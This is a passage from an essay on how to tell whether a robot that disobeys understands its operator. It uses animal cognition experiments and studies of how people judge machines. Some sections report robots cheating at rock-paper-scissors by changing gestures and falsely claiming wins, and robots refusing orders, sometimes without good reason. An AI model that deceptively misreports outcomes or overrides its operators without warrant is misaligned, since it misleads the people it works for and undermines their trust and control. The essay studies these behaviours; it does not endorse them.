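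The language model replaces the designer's list with what it has learned about what people commonly want. That probably works better for dinner than for what one particular shepherd wants. The kitchen robot also had no standing rule to break, and a wrong guess made its partner waste only a few steps. The designer of a sheepdog robot would still have to decide how sure the robot must be before it gives up a sheep.

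## Animal evidence and the trials it suggests for the robot

The accumulator robot and the goal-inferring robot would both leave the lame sheep behind, so a shepherd who cannot read their programs couldn't tell from this which robot it was. People who study animals always have this problem, because they can't look up how a dog or an ape decides what to do. They usually compare what an animal does in two situations that differ in only one respect.

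### Guide dogs that refuse an order

People teach guide dogs to disobey unsafe orders. A dog in harness walks where its handler directs it, but it should refuse the order "forward" when a car is coming. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017), in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, interviewed 63 British guide dog owners by telephone. When asked for examples of pleasing behaviour, the owners praised safety in traffic more than anything else. One had twice told a dog to go forward on a main road, and the dog refused both times because a car was indicating. Other owners said their dogs were unpredictable in traffic, and blamed fear, distraction or being close to home.

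These accounts are good evidence that guide dogs refuse orders and that their refusals protect people. They don't show why the dogs refuse, and the owners could see little or nothing of what the dogs were reacting to. How the dogs are trained is more informative about why they refuse.

According to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, trainers first teach the dog to move forward on a cue, using a click and a treat. Once the dog does this reliably, they put a barrier, a ditch or a low branch in its way. The trainer gives the cue but rewards the dog before it can take a step, touches the obstacle, and encourages the dog to find a way round. Trainers introduce narrow passages and traffic later. Twenty or thirty years earlier, trainers rapped obstacles with a cane to alarm the dog and walked dogs into moving cars. The Israel Guide Dog Center describes a course in which trainers stage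 hazards, such as a reversing car or a silent electric scooter, and praise the dog for staying where it is.

The Center, which is asking for donations, says this produces a dog that thinks and cares about its handler, but its description of the training supports a more modest conclusion. A dog rewarded for standing still whenever it hears "forward" and sees a car can learn to do so without considering its handler. Self-preservation probably helps, as Whole Dog Journal points out.

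Low branches are a better case, because the dog could easily walk under a branch that would hit its handler. The article concludes that the dog must be able to see the obstacle from the human's perspective. But trainers reward dogs for stopping at low branches too, so a dog could learn to treat gaps below a certain height as blocked when it is in harness. A more revealing test would be to give a short handler a dog that had always worked with a tall one. If the dog soon began to walk under branches it used to refuse, before anyone had rewarded it for this, it would seem to be taking account of the person.

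Guide dogs may not know that their owners are blind. Researchers kept nine guide dogs and nine pet dogs from reaching food that they had learned to get. The guide dogs gazed at their blind owners, and looked back and forth between owner and food, about as much as the pet dogs did with sighted owners. Seven of the guide dogs also licked their mouths noisily, compared with two of the pet dogs. A blind person can hear this, and the guide dogs had probably learned that it worked.

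Owners often attribute a dog's good judgement to their bond with it, and one owner whom Craigon and colleagues interviewed said that "you get into each other's minds". For *Does dog-human attachment affect their inter-specific cooperation?* (2002), Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues had dogs lead their owners round an obstacle course. Guide dogs, police dogs and pets performed differently, but the researchers found no significant difference in their attachment to their owners. They concluded that dogs inherit an ability to cooperate with people, and that training can modify this ability but the relationship with the owner affects it less.

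A trained refusal therefore shows that the trainers understood what a blind person needs. The dog may understand it as well, but it would behave much the same on the road if it did not. Lovelace's objection to crediting a machine with its designer's understanding applies to dogs and their trainers too.

### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. His example was his fox terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched Tony learn, and knew that he first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, and took weeks to do it promptly. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought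 that Tony understood latches.

Morgan's canon favours the accumulator as the explanation for the sheepdog robot's behaviour. But the canon is a rule of caution, not evidence that the simpler explanation is true. Morgan later added that it allows an explanation based on a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. If the shepherd had already seen the robot work out what people wanted in other situations, it would be odd to insist that a timer explains its behaviour here.

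The best-known warning against ignoring the canon is the case of Clever Hans, a horse who answered arithmetic questions in Berlin in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof. Hans could answer strangers even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, so von Osten was not cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans usually got them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unknowingly straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten up.

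A shepherd who wants to lose a sheep may also reveal this unintentionally, by looking at the animal or sounding exasperated. A robot with a camera and a microphone could respond to these signs, perhaps because its designer trained it on recordings of shepherds. Following Pfungst, an experimenter could remove the signs and see whether the robot still does what the shepherd wants. Someone who doesn't know what that is could give the orders by pressing a button.

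### Unwilling or unable

When a person succeeds, an animal that responds to the result looks the same as one that responds to the person's intention, so researchers test how animals respond when a person fails. In the standard experiment, a person sometimes refuses to give the animal food and sometimes tries but fails. The animal gets no food in either case, so any difference in its behaviour must come from how the person acted.

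In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested twelve chimpanzees in a zoo. An experimenter passed them fruit through a hole in a clear panel. In some trials the experimenter was unwilling to give them the fruit and pulled it back teasingly. In others the experimenter was unable to, because he or she clumsily dropped it or the hole was too small. The chimpanzees produced more behaviours, and left earlier, when the experimenter was unwilling than when the experimenter was unable.

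According to *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), the chimpanzees begged and protested more at teasing than at a blocked hole, but not significantly more than at clumsiness. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than with a blocked hole. So neither measure alone distinguished the unwilling experimenter from both kinds of unable experimenter. Researchers have since reported differing reactions in similar tests with capuchin monkeys, horses, macaques and grey parrots, though they tested only six capuchins and three parrots. Human infants show the difference from nine months of age.

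Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, adapted the experiment for 51 pet dogs. The experimenter passed treats to each dog through a gap in a transparent partition. She then pulled a treat away, dropped it, or found that a colleague had closed the gap. Each time, the treat ended up on the floor in front of her. The dogs had learned that they could walk round the partition, and the researchers measured how long they waited before doing so. The researchers reasoned that a dog would hesitate to take a treat the experimenter meant to keep, but not one she had meant to give it.

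On average, a dog spent 43% of its total waiting time in the unwilling condition, 32% in the clumsy one and 25% in the blocked one. Dogs sat or lay down 17 times, 11 of them in the unwilling condition. They stopped moving their tails 18 times, 14 of them in that condition.

This result would be expected if dogs recognise what people are trying to do, but Schünemann and colleagues gave several other explanations. The experimenter said "ha-ha!" when she withheld the treat on purpose, "oops!" when she dropped it and "oh!" when she found the gap closed. Pet dogs have heard such noises all their lives and may have learned to associate some of them with being allowed to take food. The experimenter also knew which condition she was performing, so she could have signalled to the dogs unintentionally, as Hans's questioners did. The researchers argued that if the dogs had only learned associations,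 their different histories would have made their behaviour vary more.

A further problem with the blocked condition is that a closed gap evidently prompts some dogs to walk round the partition, whatever they think of the person behind it. Twelve dogs did this as soon as they saw the gap close, so the researchers repeated the familiarisation with them before continuing.

Völter and colleagues removed several of these cues. Their experimenter stayed silent, kept a neutral expression and wore a face mask, and the dogs could not reach her or the food. In two experiments with 48 dogs each, the dogs spent more time away from the experimenter, and more time sitting or lying down, when she teased them than when she was clumsy. In the first experiment, software tracking the dogs' bodies with eight cameras showed the same pattern without relying on a human observer. But the dogs in that experiment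 stayed away longest when the holes were blocked, although the experimenter was then willing to feed them. The dogs seem to have considered whether food was likely to arrive, which depends on more than a person's willingness to give it.

In the second experiment, one woman teased each dog and another was clumsy, but the dogs did not treat the two differently in later tests. Of the 47 dogs that approached one of the women, 47% went to the clumsy one first. When both women pointed to bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. If the dogs had concluded that only the clumsy woman was willing to feed them, this had no measurable effect on their choices a few minutes later.

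The two teams also interpreted similar behaviour differently. Schünemann and colleagues expected a dog that understood the experimenter to wait longer when she was unwilling, while Völter and colleagues expected it to give up sooner. Both predictions were sensible, because waiting meant holding back from someone else's food in one experiment and hoping to be fed in the other. But the first team thought that sitting down might be meant to appease the experimenter or be a trick that usually earns a treat, while the second took it as a sign that the dog no longer expected food. Sitting down is therefore not enough to show what a dog intends. The experiments are strong because they compare conditions and because the teams predicted the difference beforehand.

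### What apes make of a mistaken person

Beliefs are harder to test than intentions because, when a person's belief is true, an animal can use the facts alone to predict what they will do. Researchers therefore set up tests in which the person has a false belief.

In the classic version, a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. Children have to say where Sally will think the marble is. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) also describes nonverbal versions. In some, the participant has to act, for example by opening a box for the person, and in others researchers only record where the participant looks.

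For years, researchers had no reliable evidence that apes could pass any of these tests. Call and Tomasello (2008) described a view they had once held themselves, that apes predict what others will do from past experience but do not understand the goals, perceptions and beliefs behind it. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while a camera tracked their eyes. An actor saw an object hidden in one place, and someone moved it while he was away. When he came back, the apes tended to look first towards where he would wrongly expect to find it. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, pointed out that people had until then thought other animals could not do this.

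Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, observed that the apes in the earlier test could have succeeded by expecting the actor to go to the last place where he saw the object. In their own test, an ape had to work out what a person wanted and help him get it, which makes this experiment the closest of these to the sheepdog robot.

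Thirty-four apes first learned to unlock two boxes. In the test, an experimenter put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other, either while the experimenter watched or while he was out of the room. The experimenter then tugged at the lid of the first box without success, looked helpless, and pushed both boxes within the ape's reach. If he had not seen the move, he presumably wanted the object, so the ape should open the box that now held it. If he had seen the move, he must have wanted to open the empty box for some other reason.

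The apes opened the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the experimenter had missed the move and in 53.1% when he had seen it. The experimenter tugged in the same way at the end of both conditions, so his tugging alone can't explain the difference. The apes got a grape whichever box they chose, and they did not improve over their six trials, so they probably did not learn the answer during the test.

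But when the experimenter knew that the first box was empty, the apes chose at random. They behaved as if they understood the mistaken person but not the well-informed one. Buttelmann and colleagues suggested that apes may find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box.

A second study, with 29 of the same apes, tested whether they were following a simpler rule, that a person who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. In one condition the experimenter left before anyone had put the object in a box, so he didn't know where it was but had no false belief about it. The apes opened the box with the object 50.1% of the time in this condition, compared with 72.0% when he had a false belief, which counts against the simpler rule.

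The apes could still have been following a rule, which is to expect people to search for an object where they last saw it and to help them find it when they do. The experimenter with the false belief was tugging at the box where he had last seen the object. The other two were not tugging at the place where they had last seen it, since one had watched the move and the ignorant one had last seen it in the assistant's hands. This rule fits all the results, and Buttelmann and colleagues had raised it against the earlier study. The assistant also behaved furtively when moving the object behind the mistaken experimenter's back, which might have made that object more interesting to the apes.

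Both ape studies adapted tests designed for human infants, and several laboratories have since failed to reproduce the infant results. In 2021, for example, Dora Kampis and colleagues reported that an attempt in two laboratories had not reproduced the results of the looking test on which Krupenye's was modelled. These failures make it harder to be sure what such tests measure, though they don't show that the apes' results were wrong. The evidence that apes know when someone is ignorant is stronger. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported that three bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where it was.

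### The logical problem

The rule about where people last saw things illustrates a general difficulty. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in 2003 that the usual experiments cannot show whether chimpanzees reason about minds or only about behaviour. The philosopher Robert Lurz later called this the logical problem.

The argument is that animals cannot observe a mental state directly. An ape that attributes an intention to someone must infer it from something it can observe, such as a movement, a direction of gaze or an earlier event, and then use it to decide what to do. But another ape could go straight from the same observation to the same action without attributing an intention, and both apes would behave identically in the experiment. For any single result that seems to show mind-reading, somebody can therefore write a behaviour rule that also predicts it.

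Gácsi, Miklósi and colleagues (2004), in *Are readers of our face readers of our minds?*, made the same distinction for dogs that seem to know when people are paying attention. Such a dog may be sensitive to signs such as visible eyes or the direction of the head, which is behaviour reading, or it may represent the person's state of mind, which is intention reading. The shepherd's two illustrative robots differ in the same way. The accumulator robot sets its speed directly from orders and time, while the goal-inferring robot infers a probable wish from the orders and sets its speed from that wish.

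A common reply is that behaviour rules become unwieldy as the evidence grows. The psychologist Andrew Whiten compared mind-reading to having a single variable between many observations and many actions. Suppose five signs can show that a shepherd wants a sheep left behind, and a robot can respond in four ways. A robot that links each sign directly to each response needs 5 × 4 = 20 links, while one that connects them through a variable for what the shepherd wants needs 5 + 4 = 9. If the second robot learns a sixth sign, it can immediately use that sign for all four responses.

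This is a good reason to prefer the variable once an animal has shown many of the links, although Povinelli and his colleagues could answer that the variable might stand for a kind of behaviour, such as "acting like someone about to drop a sheep", rather than a mental state. This objection matters less for the robot, because it meets the requirement in the narrow question if one item in its program combines all the signs that a shepherd wants a sheep left and affects everything the robot does in response.

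### Heyes's goggles

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment meant to avoid the logical problem. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. The chimpanzee then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg from either for food. It has never seen how anyone behaves in these goggles, so it has no behaviour rule to apply. If it begs from the person who can see, it must be using its own experience of seeing and not seeing.

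Fumihiro Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with the false-belief test in 2019. Their apes first encountered a screen that looked solid from a distance. Up close, it was solid for some apes and see-through for others. The apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind such a screen while someone moved an object. Only the apes that knew the screen as solid looked towards the place where the actor had last seen the object, as though expecting him to be wrong. Both groups watched the same film, so the actor's visible behaviour could not explain the difference.

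Lurz and others have argued that a chimpanzee could pass even the goggles test by following a behaviour rule. A chimpanzee wearing the opaque pair finds that it can't reach for things or avoid bumping into them. It could learn from this that the goggles block the line between a face and an object, and that whoever wears them won't respond to what is in front of them. It would then choose the right person without any idea of what seeing is like. Defenders of the experiment can reply that a chimpanzee that expects this of a stranger, from its own experience alone, has understood a good deal about seeing. The disagreement is partly about how much "seeing" has to include.

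The method is useful for the robot even if this dispute is never settled. A chimpanzee that has never seen anybody wear the goggles can't have learned a rule about them from watching people. The experimenter avoids ready-made rules by choosing a situation that they could not have included.

### Four trials for the sheepdog robot

Bayes' rule shows why the shepherd learned so little from the original episode. Suppose the shepherd thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is the goal-inferring one and an 80% chance that it is an accumulator, odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the goal-inferring robot would have left the sheep with probability 0.95 and the accumulator with probability 0.90. The episode then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the 20% to about 21%. To learn more, the shepherd needs a situation in which the two robots would act differently.

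The experimenter can give the same orders in every trial, two calls of "faster" four seconds apart, and change only the circumstances. The robots would respond as follows.

| Trial | Accumulator robot | Goal-inferring robot |
|---|---|---|
| The shepherd cannot see the lame sheep | Leaves it three seconds after the second order | Keeps the flock together, if it considers what the shepherd can see |
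| A storm explains the hurry | Leaves the lame sheep three seconds after the second order | Keeps the flock together |
| A healthy sheep is slower than the lame one | Leaves the healthy sheep, and perhaps the lame one too | Keeps the healthy sheep |
| The abandoned sheep catches up | Takes it back and slows to its pace | Leaves it behind again without a new order |

In the first trial, a hedge hides the lame sheep from the shepherd but not from the robot. The shepherd doesn't know that any sheep is lame, so his orders aren't evidence that he wants this one left. The robot needs to understand only what he can and can't see, not how the field looks to him. *Canine perspective-taking* (2023) describes this as the more basic of two levels of perspective-taking, the one human infants reach about two years earlier. A robot that infers goals would still fail the trial if its designer had assumed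 that shepherds notice everything, so failure would not prove that the robot had no model of its operator.

In a stricter version, based on the goggles, the robot first goes behind two hurdles that look the same from the front and finds that its camera can see through only one of them. The shepherd then stands behind one of the hurdles. A rule such as "ignore orders when there is a hurdle in the way" would treat the two hurdles alike.

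In the storm case, the goal-inferring robot learned nothing from repeated orders. Like the clumsy experimenter, the storm gives the same outward behaviour a different cause.

In the third trial, going faster would leave behind a slow, healthy sheep instead of the lame one. The accumulator drops whichever sheep is slowest. A robot that works backwards from the order to the shepherd's wish would hold its pace, because "faster" is now a poor way to get rid of the lame sheep and so weak evidence that the shepherd wants it gone. A robot with a longer list of possible wishes might infer that the shepherd was tired of the slow, healthy sheep. The experimenter should find out which wishes the designer considered before calling this a mistake.

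The fourth trial begins when the lame sheep that the robot left behind hobbles back to the flock. The accumulator has carried out its orders, so its running penalty has returned to zero. "Keep the flock together" covers the sheep again, and the accumulator slows down for it. The goal-inferring robot doesn't slow down, because it still stores a probability of 0.57 that the shepherd wants this animal left. The trial resembles the test in which dogs met the teasing woman and the clumsy woman again. It is the least decisive of the four, because a designer could easily make an accumulator that stays in its fast mode for ten minutes.

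A type-I robot would keep the flock together in the first three trials because it always does. The experimenter therefore has to mix in repeats of the original situation, in which the right response is to leave the sheep. Animal researchers similarly put ordinary feeding trials between tests so that the animal continues to expect food. The experimenter would also be wise to count only the robot's first response in each new situation and not to correct it afterwards, since a robot that learns quickly could pick up the answers during the trials.

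### New situations and patched rule books

Sensors fail and sheep are unpredictable, so suppose that in each trial a goal-inferring robot would give the response expected of it 90% of the time, and an accumulator would give that same response 10% of the time. Each trial in which the robot responds this way multiplies the odds that it infers goals by 9. If it does so in all four trials and the errors are independent, the odds are multiplied by 6,561, and the shepherd's original odds of 1 to 4 become about 1,640 to 1.

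Those odds count against a plain accumulator, but not against one whose designer has added a rule for each trial: ignore orders when the shepherd can't see the sheep, ignore them when a storm is coming, never drop a healthy animal, and don't take back a sheep that you have left. A robot with these rules would also pass all four trials. Because of the logical problem, somebody can always write such a list once the results are known.

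However, the designer had to write the list before the trials. If he had a one in four chance of thinking of each complication, independently of the others, the chance that he covered all four is 1 in 256. A goal-inferring robot needs only one model to cover all four. A run of successes in situations nobody foresaw is therefore stronger evidence of goal inference than a single success, which could come from one lucky rule. The argument fails if the designer knew the complications in advance, and a designer who has read about these four trials could easily write all four rules.

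The experimenter can respond by combining circumstances. Suppose a storm is coming, but the shepherd has his back to it and has not heard the forecast, so the storm can't be why he wants to go faster. A goal-inferring robot that considers what he can see should leave the lame sheep after the second order, as it would on a fine day. The patched robot keeps the flock together because it has a rule to ignore orders when a storm is coming.

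The designer can patch that as well. But the number of combinations doubles with every new circumstance, so ten circumstances that may or may not hold give 1,024 situations. Writing a separate response for each would be like compiling a small version of Block's table of conversations. A designer who wanted to save work would look for what the responses have in common, and would probably find that they depend on what the shepherd knows and is trying to achieve. A program that calculated those two things and chose its speed accordingly would be a model of the operator rather than a list of patches.

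No finite set of trials can rule out that the robot is relying on a long list. A manufacturer with enough money could cover 1,024 situations, and the robot would pass every trial drawn from them. The shepherd's best precaution is to do what Pfungst did with the horse and ask questions whose answers nobody could have supplied. The shepherd should have someone else invent the situations after the robot has left the factory, and should not reveal them to the designer.

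## How people judge a robot that disobeys

People asked what the sheepdog robot understood only because it surprised the shepherd by not keeping the flock together. Psychologists have tested the effect of such surprises and found that they make people somewhat more likely to think a machine has a mind.

### Unpredictable machines

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) proposed that people attribute minds to machines partly to understand and predict them. If so, a machine should seem to have more of a mind when it is hard to predict.

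The researchers began with two surveys of students. The more often a student's computer went wrong, the more it seemed to the student to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). But people with unreliable computers may differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers then varied predictability themselves.

In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, half of them unpredictable. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky would do one or the other, with no mention of programming. Participants rated the gadgets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as intentions, consciousness and having a mind of their own. The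 unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02, compared with 1.69 for the predictable ones. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't just rating them higher on everything.

The researchers had told people to answer literally, but it is hard to know whether they did. In a similar experiment, 23 people rated gadgets while in a brain scanner. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that is also active when people think about other people's minds. This suggests the answers were not just figures of speech, although that region is also involved in processing rewards and prediction errors.

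Another of their experiments is more useful for the shepherd's case because we know what the machine was doing. At a museum in Chicago, 55 visitors used a computer to ask the robot Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The answers came in random order and had nothing to do with the questions. Some visitors got five of each answer, some got eight yeses and two noes, and some got eight noes and two yeses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the evenly split Asimo scored 1.87 for mental qualities, the one that mostly said yes 1.57, and the one that mostly said no 1.26. The gap between the first two was not significant by itself. People attributed the most mind to the version they found hardest to predict, though none of the three understood the questions.

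People also attribute more of a mind to a machine when they have a reason to predict what it will do. Sixty-three people watched videos that ended before a household robot had finished what it was doing. Those who were paid a dollar for each correct guess about what came next rated the robot's mental qualities at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for those who only watched. The shepherd's robot surprised him, and he also needed to predict what it would do because he had sheep to get home.

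All these averages are close to the bottom of their scales, so surprise only made people a little less sure that the machine had no mind. The samples were also small. Three of the same researchers had reported a related finding in 2008, that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in objects. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated part of that work and did not find convincing support for it. PCI RR, the peer-review body that assessed the new study, called it a non-replication. This does not refute the separate claim about unpredictability, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these experiments.

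### A robot that cheats

The sheepdog robot also broke a rule, which may affect observers differently from unpredictability alone. In 2010 Short, Hart and colleagues tested this with Nico, a humanoid robot that played rock-paper-scissors. Hart explains in the teaching slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that a game lasted 20 rounds and that Nico cheated some players in three of them. It either announced that it had won a round it had lost or changed its hand gesture after seeing the result.

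*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in the earlier experiment talked more to the robot when it cheated. Participants also attributed more agency (roughly, the capacity to act on intentions) to the robot when it changed its gesture than when it only made a false announcement. This makes sense, because a robot that announces the wrong winner may have misread the hands, while one that changes a losing gesture into a winning one appears to want to win.

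In 2015 Litoiu and colleagues had a robot cheat to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other case. They may be especially alert to being cheated, or they may look for someone to blame when things go badly for them. Surprise can't easily explain the result, since a robot that cheats to lose is surely at least as surprising as one that cheats to win.

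The sheepdog robot broke its rule in the shepherd's favour, so it is more like the robot that cheated to lose. If the result from games also holds for herding, shepherds will more readily see a mind in a robot that works against them than in one that helps them. This bias would make it harder to find out whether a robot understands what people want.

Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any breach of social norms would have the same effect as cheating. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot. The first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, the robot cheated by changing its gesture and claiming the win, swore, insulted the player, or (in the control group) said it needed to stretch its hand. People reacted emotionally to all three breaches, mostly with amusement when the robot swore. The people it cheated spoke 35% of their words during those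 two rounds, compared with 7% in the control group.

After the game, the players answered questions about the robot in writing. Only the cheated group was significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent or as having beliefs, intentions or desires. For example, one player wrote that it had "rigged the game in his own favor". However, the cheated group did not differ significantly from the players the robot had sworn at or insulted, so it isn't clear that cheating has a stronger effect than swearing or insults.

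A person outside the room operated the robot, which had nothing to gain from winning. The researchers had decided in advance that it would cheat on the first two losses after round 10. This rule is even simpler than the accumulator robot's, but it was enough to make people write about the robot's intentions.

### Could not or would not

When people fail, we judge them by whether the cause seems to be lack of ability or lack of effort. We tend to feel sorry for a student who studied hard and failed an exam, but not for one who went to parties instead of studying. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), tested whether people judge robots the same way.

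The study's 63 participants watched seven videos of a Nao robot failing at a task. In one, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw the giraffe slip from the robot's hands, and the others saw the robot grasp it properly and then throw it away. The giraffe missed the box in both versions. On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the robot's agency at 2.80 when it seemed not to be trying and 2.12 when it seemed unable. They rated blame at 2.04 when it seemed not to be trying and 1.55 when it seemed unable. They were also slightly more disappointed in the robot that seemed not to try, but no angrier with it, and no less willing to help it or let it try again.

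Van der Woerdt and Haselager acknowledge that surprise may explain much of this, because people also found the throwing robot less predictable. When they adjusted for predictability, the difference in agency shrank but remained significant, while the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. They measured everything at the same time, so this adjustment cannot show what caused what.

The shepherd saw both kinds of behaviour within a few seconds. At first the robot seemed unable to go faster, but its sharp acceleration showed that it could have gone faster all along. The earlier slowness therefore looks like reluctance and the acceleration like a change of mind, though an accumulator robot would look the same.

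People also blame a machine more when it is called an "autonomous robot". Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impaled a car worker's shoulder. The accounts blamed nobody and differed only in whether they mentioned a "machine" or an "autonomous robot". On seven-point scales, people rated the robots 0.27 points higher for agency and 0.29 higher for blame. In a second experiment with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35, but people did not rate the robots as any more able to feel. In the first experiment, people blamed the human safety manager just as much whichever term was used.

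The designer's remark that the type-II robot is "a bit more intelligent" may well make its behaviour seem more deliberate, as the label did in these experiments. The remark is better evidence than a label chosen by an experimenter, because the designer knows what is in the program. But it is as consistent with the program having a new timer as with it having a model of the shepherd.

### A refusal with a reason

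Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, found that people trusted a robot that disobeyed when it had a good reason and stated it, though one might expect them to distrust it, particularly if they found it hard to predict. The researchers recruited 60 volunteers from two US Navy research centres and analysed the answers of the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks.

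The volunteers read about two warehouse robots that a remote worker was testing. Both robots obeyed an order to put a pallet in an empty part of the warehouse. The worker then ordered each to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other apologised, said that blocking an emergency exit would violate safety regulations, and left the pallet where it was. Every volunteer rated both robots, and the researchers varied which robot came first and the robots' names.

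| Measure | Range | Robot that refused | Robot that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 4.27 | 3.62 |
| Moral trust | 0 to 5 | 4.26 | 3.46 |
| Intention to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 4.38 | 2.86 |
| How often descriptions of a trustworthy robot fit it | 11 steps | 9.63 | 8.63 |
| Single rating for "trustworthy" | 0 to 5 | 3.75 | 2.84 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and they agree with an earlier study by the same two researchers. Volunteers were much more willing to have the refusing robot with them for a very hard task than the obedient one. But they rated it only slightly more reliable, and were just as keen to have a good way to monitor its decisions.

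The refusing robot naturally scored lower for following directions. It also scored 0.76 points lower for predictability on the 11-point scale. Individual answers varied so much that a gap this size could easily be due to chance in a group of 55, although the earlier study found a similar gap.

On the same scale, the refusing warehouse robot had its biggest advantages in giving appropriate information (4.16 points) and feedback (2.69 points). McFarland's sheepdog robot gave neither when it left the lame sheep, so these results are a poor guide to how far a shepherd would trust it. The warehouse robot also kept a rule by refusing an order, which is the reverse of what the sheepdog robot did and makes it more like a type-I robot that could talk.

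The volunteers also didn't need to think that the warehouse robot understood the worker. Its explanation mentioned only the exit and the regulations, and a robot that checked orders against a list of rules could have given it. (A machine's stated reason may not be the actual cause of its behavior.) People can therefore have good reason to trust a robot that disobeys even if it has no model of its operator.

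### Wrong and unexplained departures

The warehouse robot was right about the exit, but Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that a robot that sometimes refuses for no good reason, or overlooks real hazards, might be trusted less than one that always obeys. They were collecting data on such mistakes when they published.

*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that can refuse orders, has people compare ways of refusing. In one example, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot may lift it anyway, say that it is worried someone will be hurt, or offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for trust, blame, appropriateness and four other qualities. The ratings could show whether sympathy or a practical alternative makes a refusal more acceptable. But in this example the robot is again right to refuse, and it explains itself.

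The robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors is a closer match for an unexplained override. It changed its gesture, claimed the win and carried on. Players rated it less fair than the robots that swore, insulted them or stretched. But the players lost a round because the robot cheated, whereas the shepherd got what he wanted.

How people judge a robot that disobeys probably depends a great deal on whether they agree with its decision. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite work by Malle and Phillips, who found that people trusted a robot more when its choice in a moral dilemma matched their own view. The shepherd would then trust the sheepdog robot for leaving the lame sheep, while a neighbour who watched the same program at work but thought it cruel to abandon the animal would not.

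A better sheepdog experiment would separately vary whether the operator wanted the sheep left behind and whether the robot explained itself. Observers would see the robot accelerate the same way each time. If those who knew the operator was pleased thought the robot understood more, they would be judging it by the result.

### What the observer's impression is worth

These studies measure when people attribute minds, agency or trustworthiness to machines, not whether the machines have them. The random Asimo and the scheduled cheat show how far people's attributions can differ from what a machine actually has. If a surprised shepherd would be equally likely to feel understood by either of the two illustrative robots, his feeling is not evidence of which one he has.

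Attributing a mind to a machine seems to make people more comfortable with it. In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues showed 42 people videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and asked them to think of two of these as having human qualities and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the first two, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the researchers did not check whether the participants' predictions were more accurate. A shepherd who decides that his robot understood him may wrongly feel that he knows what it will do next.

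Under Dennett's intentional stance, the value of the shepherd's impression depends on how well it predicts what the robot does. He should therefore test it with a prediction, for example that the robot won't abandon the lame sheep when a storm is coming, and give up the impression if the robot leaves the sheep behind.

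## Tests of language models and the agents built on them

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers until it follows instructions. Unlike the sheepdog robot, it does not run on rules that a designer wrote line by line, but anyone can ask it in plain words what its operator wants.

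Suppose a language model ran the sheepdog robot, with "keep the flock together" in its written instructions and each "faster" arriving as a message. If the shepherd asked the robot whether he had wanted to lose the lame sheep, it might well say yes. Tests of language models help show how reliable that answer would be, and whether a model that can give it would also act on it.

### The dispute over false-belief tests

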